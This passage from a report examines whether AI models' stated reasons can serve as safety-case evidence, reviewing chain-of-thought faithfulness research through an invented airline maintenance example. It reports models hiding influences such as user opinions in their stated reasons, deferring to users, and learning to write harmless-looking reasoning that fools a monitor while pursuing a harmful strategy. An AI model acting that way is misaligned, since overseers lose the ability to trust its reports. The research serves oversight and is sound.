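Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. For each attribute *f*, *d* is A's lead over B and *β* is the weight inferred from the model's choices. The main driver of the predicted choice is the attribute with the largest product *βd* in favour of that choice.

This formula predicted 80% of new choices without using any rationale. The attribute the model named matched the inferred driver 61% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for naming one of the four at random, so the reports contain information. Models also almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

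The 61% somewhat understates how well the models did. When the formula predicts the wrong choice, its "driver" favours the option that the model rejected, so the model will naturally name something else. If every match came from the 80% of cases with a correct prediction, the match rate in those cases would be about 76%. The stated reason would still differ from the inferred one in about a quarter of them, though some of these may be near ties between two attributes, and the formula is only an approximation.

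### Training models to give predictive reasons

Researchers have also tried to train models to give reasons that support better predictions. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used the simulation test itself as the training signal. In one version they planted a cue in a question, such as the user's opinion, and treated the question without the cue as the altered case. Each round of training had four steps:

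1. The model answers both versions of the question, with a chain of thought.
2. Another model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer for the version with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought to say openly that the cue influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to produce a text from which the simulator predicts correctly.
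4. Training makes the successful texts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

The score combined the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers that the simulator identified correctly, so a model could not score well by always attributing its answers to the cue. For gpt-oss-120b, the score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, about logical entailment, the share of influenced answers that the simulator identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Merely instructing a model to reason faithfully helped much less.

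One question was whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested that it was not. Before training, the model agreed without citing the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, but wrote that it would adjust its answer to fit the user's view and again answered "no". The training changed the model's stated reasons, but the user's opinion still influenced its answer. If similar training led the airline's model to report that the departure time counted, its engineers would learn something important, but the claim that the model decides only on technical condition would still be false.

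Hase and Potts also trained models on more varied changes to the questions, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". They kept only altered questions on which the simulator's own answer differed from the model's, so the simulator could not succeed by assuming the model would agree with it. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. On the other two, reading the chain of thought improved accuracy by 1.5 points before training and by 2.4 and 3 points afterwards. The tasks differ from those of Mayne and colleagues, but the small gain fits the suspicion that reasons help less when common sense gives the wrong prediction.

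Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with the simpler reward described earlier, which is given for mentioning an insertion exactly when it changed the answer. The insertions were either random words or hints about a user's or teacher's opinion. Training raised the correlation between influence and mention, including on questions from other datasets.

Cheah and colleagues separately trained the models to answer yes or no when asked if an inserted word had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, but their explanations still omitted the word's influence and sometimes stated that it had no effect. So a model can identify an influence when asked about it directly and still leave it out of its explanation.

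Another problem is that the researchers measured influence only once, on the original model, and did not update the measurements as training changed it. They acknowledge that the model's decisions may have drifted towards the old measurements, which would raise the score without making its explanations more honest.

### Influences that the training did not cover

Both methods can reward a model only for reporting influences that the trainers have identified. A model might therefore learn only to mention a sentence endorsing an answer when its own answer agrees with that sentence. It would score well on planted opinions, but this would not lead it to report the influence of a mechanic's confident tone or the length of an aircraft's history.

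The results suggest that much of what models learn is narrow. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between training on cues and training on varied changes. Cues against an answer were also difficult, even though every question had only two options and evidence against one therefore supported the other. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. In Cheah and colleagues' study, Llama trained on random words improved slightly on user opinions, with a correlation of 0.18. Qwen did not, and models trained on user opinions did not improve on random words.

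More varied training seems to help. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and ran experiments to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in a program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30. The original names had caused the error, although nobody had planted them to mislead the model.

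Karvonen and colleagues trained models to say whether a given change to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved, including on prompts from a new source and on planted hints, although the training contained no such hints. Training models to give explanations in their own words had weaker and mixed results. The weaker results are a serious limitation for an assurance case, because someone must already have thought of a possible cause to ask a yes-or-no question about it. Once the airline has thought of the departure time, it can test its effect directly by changing it in the report, as Karvonen and colleagues note.

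They also treat the agent's explanations as hypotheses and accept only the measured effects of the changes as ground truth. The same reasoning applies to any rationale that passes a simulation test. If moving the departure changes the verdict, the evidence that the departure matters comes from the experiment, and the rationale at most helped someone decide what to test.

Even the newest models tested make simple mistakes in predicting their own answers. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, added a misleading statement to an arithmetic problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 then answered 622 in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both answered no when asked whether the added statement would change their answers.

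Zeng and colleagues score models' predictions of their own behaviour against a simple rule that ignores the details of the case. If a model's answer changes in only 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but shows no self-knowledge. Training improved the models' scores on this stricter measure, but they did not consistently predict their own behaviour better than they predicted other models' behaviour. They may have learned how language models in general respond to changes in a prompt.

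### Consistency as a training goal

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for such agreement directly. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it cannot detect that a model says one thing about itself and does another. They propose adding a term that compares responses:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)]$$

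The first term is the ordinary training objective for a model with parameters *θ*. In the second, *φ* is 0 if the responses *y*₁ and *y*₂ to two related inputs are consistent and −1 if they are not, and *λ* sets the weight given to consistency. For example, one input might ask the model how it treats departure times, and the other might be a maintenance report.

A developer can train the model to change its description to fit its behaviour, or its behaviour to fit its description. If the airline's model wrongly describes itself as ignoring departure times, the second option would train it to ignore them. That would be better for safety than training it to report that it uses them, provided that the change held on reports outside the training set. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the idea to refusals. A model describes how it handles a type of request and separately responds to an example, and the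 two agree if the description predicts the response.

Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that defers every repair and says so is consistent but dangerous. Pres and colleagues note that training may lead to useless answers of this kind, so they keep the ordinary objective alongside the new one. They also acknowledge that consistency may reduce performance on tasks that need flexibility, and cite work in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users.

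Their proposed test for chains of thought alters the factors that the chain of thought called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. This would reveal that the second hydraulic system did not affect the verdict, but it would miss any effect of the departure time, because the test varies only factors that the model cited.

### Whether the reasons are sufficient

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) closes that gap by also testing factors the explanation omits. It distinguishes two ways a reader might interpret an explanation. A cited factor is necessary if changing it would change the verdict, and sufficient if keeping it while removing the other changeable information would preserve the verdict. For example, the leak rate could be necessary for deferral but not sufficient, if the model defers slow leaks only when the aircraft leaves soon.

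Larger models are better at identifying what would change their decisions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own decision would change. The faithfulness of these explanations rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' explanations also agreed more closely with the reasons people gave, so part of the rise may come from larger models deciding more as people do, in which case the obvious edit would change their decision.

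*What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*, by Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, tests whether a model's stated reasons are enough to settle its verdict, which is harder to achieve than finding one change that would reverse it. The model gives a verdict and an explanation, then writes other inputs that could have the same explanation. It judges these inputs too, and the experimenters compare the new verdicts with the original. If they differ, something the explanation left out must have affected them.

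For the airline, the model would write further reports in which the leak is well below the limit, the fluid level is normal and a second system is available. In some, the aircraft might leave within the hour, and in others it might stay overnight. If the model deferred the repair only for aircraft leaving within the hour, its explanation would be insufficient. But the explanation would pass if the model never varied the departure time.

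Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were insufficient even in this favourable setting, where the model chose the alternatives itself. The result was no better for larger models or for models that performed better on the task. Vagueness may explain some failures, since "well below the limit" could mean one drop a minute or three. A vague reason can still be true, but an engineer cannot tell from it at what point the model's verdict would change.

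They also prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one mix of inputs and insufficient for another if the verdict varies among inputs that share that explanation. The airline's paragraph, for example, might predict the verdict perfectly at an airport where every aircraft leaves within the hour but fail at a base where aircraft stay overnight.

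## The argument from a stated reason to a safety claim

The airline wants to use paragraphs like the one about the leaking fitting as evidence about every defect the model will sort. Written out in full, its argument has five steps:

1. The model marked the leak "safe to defer" and gave as its reasons the slow leak, the normal fluid level and the second hydraulic system.
2. These reasons name what caused the verdict.
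3. These factors ought to decide whether a leak can wait.
4. The model will decide on the same factors, or their equivalents for other defects, throughout its operating conditions: every aircraft, airport and kind of defect it will handle.
5. So the airline can rely on its verdicts there.

The rebutting and undercutting defeaters described earlier can both threaten this argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) adds undermining defeaters, which are reasons to distrust the evidence itself.

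Even the first step is open to an undermining defeater, because the paragraph the airline has on file may not be what the model wrote while deciding. Some developers show users only the final response and withhold the chain of thought. The airline's software might also request the verdict in one call and the reasons in another, in which case the run that wrote the paragraph didn't make the decision. The airline can repair this step by logging the complete input and output of every call, along with the model's version and settings. It will need the same records to rerun a report later.

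### Whether the reasons caused the verdict

Only experiments on the model can support the claim that the stated reasons caused the verdict. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) noted that engineers still lacked concrete methods for producing evidence that an explanation of a model is correct. Researchers have since planted influences, edited chains of thought and tested whether explanations predict other verdicts, but each method tests only part of the claim. Barez and colleagues point out that rarely mentioning hints shows that a model's rationales are unfaithful, but mentioning them often does not show that the other stated reasons had any effect or that the rationale names every important cause.

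Two sound tests can therefore give different results for the same paragraph. The landing-gear paragraph passes a test that varies the leak rate, because it names the leak rate, which matters, but it fails one that varies the departure time. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the choice of comparisons needs its own justification, which can come from what the explanation is meant to explain, from rules about what it must disclose, or from the purpose of the disclosure. The paper applies this to a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for selecting the reasons in adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender turned them down. The airline's claim determines much of the choice. The claim is that the model decides *only* on technical condition, so the tests have to vary non-technical factors, and testing the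 leak rate alone is not enough.

Lee and colleagues give a template for a root-cause argument in an AI safety case. The developer describes what happened, proposes competing hypotheses about the cause, and reports the evidence used to decide between them, such as audits, counterfactual tests and ablations (removing part of a system to see what changes). A model's stated reason belongs among these hypotheses. The airline would list "the model deferred because the leak was slow" alongside "the model deferred because the aircraft was about to leave" and "the model deferred because the mechanic sounded sure", then test the model on altered reports that could distinguish between them.

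Running such experiments on every verdict would take a lot of time and computation. Barez and colleagues suggest training a second model, a verifier, to recognise chains of thought that had no effect on the answer. Each training example would pair a chain of thought that produced the answer with a plausible one for the same prompt that includes steps with no effect on the answer. The verifier could then screen thousands of rationales with much less computation. But somebody must first establish which chains of thought produced their answers, and it is an open question whether verifiers learn anything meaningful from such pairs. The verifier could also pass a rationale whose steps all affected the answer but which leaves out the departure time.

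### What a rationale's silence is worth

Suppose the airline skips these experiments, and its engineers instead read every paragraph and treat a verdict as sound if the paragraph mentions no improper influence. The usefulness of this check depends on how often the paragraphs mention an improper influence when there is one.

The figures that follow are invented. Out of 1,000 verdicts, an irrelevant detail such as the departure time moved 80, or 8%. Let *b* be this share, and let *m* be the share of moved verdicts whose rationale gives the detail as a reason. Assume also that no rationale blames the detail when it had no effect. Among the rationales that are silent about the detail, the share of moved verdicts is then

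$$\frac{b(1-m)}{1-bm}$$

| Mention rate *m* | Moved verdicts with a silent rationale | All silent rationales | Share of silent rationales whose verdict was moved | Score of silence as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78.4 | 998.4 | 7.85% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 60 | 980 | 6.1% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 8 | 928 | 0.86% | 0.82 |

The last column uses the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure from the beginning of the report. The claim is that the detail did not change the verdict, and the evidence is that the rationale does not mention the detail. Here, the rationale never mentions a detail that did not change the verdict, so *p* is 1, while *q* is 1 − *m*.

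If the model's rationales mention the detail in only 2% of the cases where it moved the verdict, the engineers would learn almost nothing from reading them. When a rationale omits the detail, the risk that the detail moved the verdict falls only from 8% to 7.85%. At a mention rate of 25%, about what one leading model achieved with planted hints in 2025, the risk falls to 6.1%. At 90%, an omission is good evidence by everyday standards that the detail didn't move the verdict, but nearly nine in every thousand rationales that omit the detail would still conceal a moved verdict. A regulator might want fewer than one dangerous failure in a million.

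If rationales sometimes mention the departure time when it had no effect, then its omission is weaker evidence that it had none. Suppose rationales mentioned the departure time in a quarter of cases, whether or not it had any effect. Of the 750 rationales that omitted it, 60 would belong to verdicts it had changed. That is 8%, the same share as among all the verdicts, so reading the rationales would not have helped. The airline therefore has to measure, for its own model and reports, how often rationales mention the departure time when it changed the verdict and when it didn't, before it can draw any conclusion from an omission.

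### What a run of clean tests is worth

The engineers would do better to look for unmentioned influences directly. They could draw 300 reports at random, change the departure time in each, run both versions often enough to rule out chance, and count the cases in which the verdict moves and the paragraph does not say why. Suppose they find none. If the true rate of such cases is *r*, the probability of 300 clean results is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. They can find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with their result by setting this probability to 5%:

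$$(1-r)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx 0.0099$$

If assessors run 300 tests and find no bad case, they can be 95% confident that the rate of bad cases is below about 1%. A single bad case among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%. To lower it to one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a bad case.

This bound applies only to the kind of influence they tested. Clean results for the departure time reveal nothing about a mechanic's tone.

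Bloomfield and Rushby explain that tests support a statistical conclusion only if engineers draw them at random from the operational profile, the mix of demands the system meets in real use. Using the system haphazardly for a while does not produce such a sample, and neither do the usual benchmarks for AI systems. If the airline took its 300 reports from one quiet maintenance base, the 1% figure would apply only to that base.

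### Whether those factors ought to decide

The manual and the engineers' own knowledge support the third step. The paragraph is useful for this step whether or not it is faithful, because it lists considerations in favour of deferral and the reader can judge whether they justify it.

The danger in this step is that a rationale may correctly report the causes of a bad verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls such a text "an honest record of flawed reasoning". *RFEval* (2026) produced such cases deliberately by giving models reasoning that argued for a wrong answer. A model whose answer depended on that reasoning was then "faithfully wrong". After adjusting for differences between models and between tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), which rules out a strong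 link but not a modest one. The airline therefore can't substitute a good record of correct verdicts for a test of faithfulness, or the reverse.

A decision can consider a relevant factor but rest on a false belief about it. Bloomfield and Rushby recount the crash of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 near Kegworth in 1989. A fan blade broke in the left engine, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew earlier versions of the 737, in which cabin air came from the right engine, so they concluded that the right engine was at fault and shut it down. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died. If asked, the pilots could have given their reasons faithfully. The source of the smoke was relevant, but they were wrong about how this aircraft supplied cabin air.

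A decision can also use true facts and weigh them badly. Suppose the model defers repair of a leak partly because mechanics have worked on the same fitting three times this month, which it takes as a sign that the fitting is sound. The repair history is relevant, but three repairs in a month suggest a fault that nobody has found. An engineer could catch the mistake if the model's explanation spelled out this inference, but would miss it if the explanation only listed "recent maintenance history" among the reasons.

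To repair this step, the airline can check every stated fact against the report and the manual. Software can do this for most of the numbers. The airline can then vary each factor to see which way the verdict changes and at what point.

Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that an explanation helps people control a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know that, Robbins argues, they can program those considerations into ordinary software and don't need machine learning.

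This is right for part of the airline's task. Comparing two drops a minute with a limit of five takes one line of code, and the airline should write it. But people can often recognise an acceptable consideration without being able to reduce it to a rule. No short program can tell from a mechanic's free text whether "damp around the union again" describes the same fault as last month's "slight seep". The airline can also know that the departure time should not count without being able to list everything that should.

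### From one report to all of them

The paragraph concerns one leak on one aircraft, whereas the safety claim covers everything the model will sort. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes such a claim as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For every input *i* that meets the assumptions *A*, the output of the system *M* must meet the guarantee *G*. *A* might be that the report is complete and the manual covers the aircraft, and *G* might be that the model does not defer a defect that needs repair before flight.

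Nobody can prove that the guarantee holds for all possible reports, so developers aim for a high enough probability that it holds, weighting each input by how often it will occur. Burton notes that nobody knows these frequencies exactly for a complex operating domain, so a measured failure rate only approximates the real one.

An invented example shows how much the frequencies can matter. Suppose the model wrongly defers 0.1% of defects on aircraft staying overnight and 2% of those on aircraft with short stops. If 10% of the test reports come from short stops, the measured failure rate is 0.29%. In a busy summer when short stops make up 60% of the reports, the actual rate with the same model is 1.24%, more than four times as high.

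The model's reasons can also vary with its operating conditions; for example, the schedule might matter only for leaks near the limit. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) separates local explanations, which concern one output, from global ones, which concern what a model generally takes into account. Robbins considers only local explanations, because someone deciding whether to act on an output needs to know about that output. A safety case needs global explanations, but the airline has several thousand local ones. Together these could support a general claim about the model only if the reports are representative and the paragraphs are faithful.

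Where the evidence is uneven, the airline can narrow the claim and have engineers sort everything else. Wang likewise recommends that researchers trust an explanation only for the task and population they tested.

#### After an update

Evidence about one version of a model does not automatically apply to the next. The developer may retrain the model, or the airline may rewrite the model's instructions, adopt a new edition of the manual or buy a different type of aircraft. Any of these changes could alter which factors affect the verdict, and a new version could give the same reassuring explanations while making its decisions differently.

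A model's stated reasons may not stay faithful, even if training improves them at first. Barez and colleagues describe an attempt to train models to give more faithful reasons, after which the models often went back to plausible but non-causal ones on complex problems. They warn that later training might bring the old behaviour back even where the first attempt worked. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby note that extrapolating from past test results assumes that the future will be like the past, an assumption that software updates, among other things, can make false.

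The airline can keep using one fixed version of the model and, after every change to the system, repeat its tests before sorting any real reports. If it rents the model from a developer, the contract should require notice before any change.

### From the right factors to reliable verdicts

Even if the first four steps were true, the conclusion would not follow. The mechanic may have miscounted the drops, or another airport may have failed to record a repair. A model that bases its decision on the right factors can still defer the repair of a dangerous leak if the report understates the leak rate.

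The argument also cannot establish a failure rate, because none of its premises includes one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that "weak" assurance might mean about one failure in a thousand, "modest" assurance one in a million, and "strong" assurance one in a billion. "The model considers the right things" is compatible with any of these rates. The airline needs a further warrant, for example that a model deciding on these factors, with reports of this quality, wrongly defers no more than one defect in a million. Evidence for that warrant would have to come from counting wrong deferrals or from a detailed understanding of the model.

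Doubts about the separate steps also add up. If the engineers are 90% confident in each of the second, third and fourth steps, and these doubts are independent, they can be only about 73% confident that all three are true.

### A dilemma about testing

Rationales add little as evidence when the airline can test the model's verdicts directly. For instance, engineers can inspect a random sample of deferred defects to find out how often the model is wrong. A faithful rationale would be more valuable when direct testing isn't possible, because failures are too rare or nobody can establish the right answer, but usually nobody has tested whether the rationales are faithful.

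Robbins's 2025 paper comes close to describing this dilemma. It separates outputs that people can verify, such as a diagnosis of skin cancer that a biopsy can confirm, from outputs they cannot, such as the choice of the best candidate for a job. Robbins argues that nobody can check the explanation itself, just as readers cannot check a translation from a language they do not know. The paper is about separate algorithms that explain a model's outputs, but the same worry applies to a model's explanations of its own outputs.

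The comparison with translation is too pessimistic, because engineers can find out whether a factor affects a verdict without knowing whether the verdict is right. If an LLM judge rates a hazard analysis as complete, engineers may have no way to confirm that it is, but they can change the author's name on the analysis and see whether the verdict changes. So when the faithfulness of a judge's stated reasons hasn't been tested, the cause is often neglect. Once it has been tested, though, the safety claim rests on the experiment rather than on the stated reasons. Robbins accepts that explanations can have a more modest role, as a "hypothesis generator".

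Testing faithfulness on tasks where the right answers are known justifies trusting the rationales on other tasks only if faithfulness carries over from one kind of task to another. The LLM judges described earlier tended to mention a date label when judging factual answers, but this tendency did not carry over to stories.

Rationales may add little where verdicts are testable, but they could still help to sort good verdicts from bad ones. A test of the verdicts gives an average error rate without showing which verdicts are wrong. In the invented example with a 90% mention rate, the airline could send an engineer the 72 verdicts whose rationales cited the departure time. Only 8 of the remaining 928 would be affected by it. The airline could rely on this sorting only if it had already measured the mention rate and found it high.

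#### Prior confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's account of testing suggests another reply. If a system runs for *n* hours without failure and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failure. After the same test, engineers who were already 95% confident that the system contained no faults can expect about 10*n* further hours without failure. Understanding a system therefore makes tests of it more informative. If faithful rationales contributed to that understanding, they would be useful even where the airline could also test the verdicts.

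This describes well how explanations and tests could work together. In conventional engineering, however, the 95% confidence comes from examining in detail how people designed and built the system. Bloomfield and Rushby find it hard to see how anyone could reach such confidence in an opaque machine-learning system. Many sound explanations would raise confidence only if they would probably have revealed a fault, which is unlikely at a mention rate of 2%.

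#### Tracking without faithfulness

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that in many cases people can assess whether an automated decision is justified if the explanation gives the kind of reasons people give for their actions and lets them track the system's behaviour. This standard does not require the explanation to be faithful to the system's internal logic.

This replaces the claim that the reasons caused the verdict with the more easily tested claim that they help people predict what the system does. That may be the right standard for deciding whether a bank treated one applicant properly. But a safety case depends on how the system handles unusual inputs, where readers can rely least on common sense. Even on ordinary inputs, the best explanations in the simulation tests described earlier removed little more than a third of the readers' errors.

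### Recording the doubts

None of these objections forces the airline to abandon its safety case, but the airline does have to address them in it. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a case is incomplete and its top claim is unsupported until the developer has resolved every potential defeater.

*Defeater Cards* offers a form for this work, based on a review of 46 papers. The form has fields for what the doubt affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the developer is responding. A shortened card for the departure time might read as follows.

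| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Affected claim | The model decides only on the technical condition of the defect |
| Defeater | A short time to departure makes deferral more likely, and the paragraphs do not mention it |
| Source | Repeated runs of the landing-gear report with two departure times |
| Rationale | The paragraphs are the only evidence for the claim |
| Assumption | The edit changed the departure time and nothing else that matters |
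| Severity | High for defects near a limit |
| Trigger | Short stops; any change to the model, its instructions or the manual |
| Scope | Hydraulic leaks; no tests yet on other defects |
| Mitigation | Remove the departure time from the input |
| Limitation | The flight number or airport may still reveal the schedule |
| Residual risk | Influences that nobody has varied |
| Status | Open |

The mitigation is to withhold the departure time from the model, so that the airline does not need to trust the model's account of whether the time mattered. This has a serious limitation, because other data can serve as a substitute for what was withheld. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of developers who remove race from a system's data, only for the system to use postcodes instead.

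They also suggest running the same case several times with the sensitive attribute set differently and comparing the decisions. The airline could submit each report with three different departure times and call an engineer whenever the verdicts differ. Unlike a test on a sample, this would check for the influence in the report the model is sorting. It would triple the number of runs, and chance variation would cause some false alarms.

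The trigger entry reopens the question after an update. Without it, a card marked "mitigated" could stay in the file for years while the developer replaced the model several times.

*Defeater Cards* warns that a developer can fill in a form dishonestly through "defeater hacking", recording many minor doubts and leaving out the serious ones so that the case looks well examined. The paper also criticises published defeaters that amount to "Unless it doesn't work". An airline would make this mistake if it wrote "unless the rationale is unfaithful", because no single test could settle that doubt. It could instead write "unless a short turnaround makes deferral more likely", which is specific enough for an engineer to investigate.

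### Whether human experts face the same objection

Safety cases rely on human judgement throughout, such as when engineers sign off repairs or experts decide which hazards are credible. People are also poor at reporting what caused their judgements, so it may seem unfair to reject a model's reasons because the model has the same weakness.

There is strong psychological evidence that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own judgements. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave plausible but wrong accounts of what had influenced them. In one, shoppers chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality and none mentioned its position. In later experiments on "choice blindness", people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter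 secretly handed them the photograph of the other one. Many did not notice, and explained why they had preferred the face they had just rejected. Wang cites both lines of research as a warning that convincing reasons may not identify what caused a decision.

This evidence shows that an expert's stated reasons are also weak evidence of what caused a judgement, but it does not make a model's reasons any stronger. Safety cases also do not normally need the expert's account to be causal. An airline accepts an engineer's signature because the engineer holds a licence, has a record of good work and is subject to inspection. It could do so without believing the engineer's account of how the decision was made.

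Barez and colleagues make a similar point in the first of three replies to the objection. In critical fields, other people can check a human expert's thinking against direct evidence, such as official documents and licences, whereas developers often use a chain of thought without this check. This is the strongest of their replies, but it describes current practice, which could change. A model with a long, well-documented record on maintenance reports would have something comparable to a licence, and that record would then be the evidence, as it is for the engineer.

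Barez and colleagues also reply that training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to separate what it thinks from what it says, which people do not normally learn to do. They cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such reasoning while still pursuing the harmful strategy. The contrast with people is less sharp than Barez and colleagues suggest, since a manager can also learn which reasons for a dismissal will satisfy a tribunal. But a developer can reward a model for acceptable-sounding reasons many thousands of times in training, without intending to teach it this separation.

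Finally, they argue that law and morality forbid us to inspect people's thoughts at will, but nothing comparable stops us from inspecting a model's internal activity. It would therefore be permissible to hold models to a higher standard, but current methods, such as the slow tracing of single prompts described earlier, cannot yet meet it routinely.

#### Copies of one model

A model's errors can also spread more widely than an engineer's. If an engineer tends to accept defects before an early departure, this affects the aircraft that engineer inspects, and a colleague on the next shift may catch the mistakes. The same tendency in the airline's model affects every aircraft in the fleet from the first day.

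A second copy of the model is also a poor replacement for the colleague. If two engineers each miss 8 of every 100 bad deferrals and their mistakes are independent, on average they will both miss fewer than 1 in 100, whereas two copies of one model may miss the same 8.

Herd and colleagues build this distinction into their method for calculating confidence. With *r* pieces of evidence for a claim and *s* against it, and a standard allowance of 2 for the lack of evidence at the start, belief and uncertainty are

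$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2} \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

A reviewer with eight pieces of evidence for a claim and none against it has a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If three reviewers each have eight different pieces, the total is 24, so belief rises to 0.92 and uncertainty falls to 0.08. When the sources depend on one another, Herd and colleagues average the opinions instead of adding the evidence. If three copies of a model read the same report and each reach a belief of 0.8, the combined belief would therefore stay at 0.8, however persuasive their written reasons were.

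Human experts are not fully independent either. Both pilots at Kegworth held the same mistaken belief about the source of the cabin air. Uniformity also has an advantage, since engineers can correct a fault in the model for the whole fleet at once, while retraining a few hundred people takes much longer. But they have to find the fault first, and agreement among copies will not help them find it.

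## How stated reasons affect the people who review the evidence

The people most likely to find such a fault are those who review the model's verdicts and the safety case built on them. They usually read the model's reasons too, and these can change their judgement whether or not the reasons are faithful. Reasons help reviewers if they make wrong verdicts easier to recognise, and do harm if they make right and wrong verdicts equally convincing.

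### Whether explanations help readers catch wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people who could follow an explanation but could not easily work out the answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates eight problems each from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an AI's answer, which was right for four and wrong for four. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a fixed fee.

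There were five groups of 25 people. The first saw only the answer, which DeepSeek-R1 had produced. The second also saw that model's chain of thought, and the third saw a short summary of the chain of thought instead. The last two groups saw arguments written by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had received the problem and the answer. One of these groups saw an argument that the answer was right, and the other saw arguments on both sides.

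| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

The last column matters most to a reviewer, since someone who accepted every answer would score 100% in both of the others.

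The results of Palod and colleagues do not support their conclusion that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who read the chain of thought accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues measure false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% in the group that read the chain of thought.

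There is better evidence that two-sided arguments are safer than one-sided ones. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the two-sided one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). But the effect size, Cohen's *h*, was 0.22, where 0.2 counts as small, and its interval ran from −0.06 to 0.51. Each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so a larger study could easily change the ranking.

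The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet DeepSeek V3, like the narrator imagined earlier, had played no part in reaching the answers. So a reviewer's feeling that they understand how a verdict was reached is very poor evidence that they do.

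Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called the chain of thought helpful and 36% of the time when they called it unhelpful. Their judgements were correct 56% of the time in the first case and 67% in the second. People who already believed an answer may have been readier to call its explanation helpful, so these figures may not mean that the feeling of understanding misled them.

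A smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), had a more encouraging result. Its 20 volunteers answered twelve questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. But explanations from a model that is usually right will help anyone who simply follows them. To find out whether readers can recognise the model's mistakes, researchers have to show them many, as Palod and colleagues did.

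A system in service would be wrong much less than half the time. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 deferrals at the airline are wrong, and its reviewers accept right and wrong verdicts at the same rates as the people who read chains of thought. They would let through 11 of the 20 wrong deferrals and object to 245 of the 980 sound ones. The airline could not work with so many false alarms, and its reviewers would soon be under pressure to object less. Trained engineers should do far better than school leavers did on exam problems, but the airline would have to measure how much better before it could count their review as a safeguard.

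### What readers overlook

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a description of a situation, and a model's judgement of whether the situation was morally acceptable, along with the model's reasoning. In some cases, they had put an error into the reasoning itself by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error and how far they would trust the system with similar judgements.

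| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Important step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
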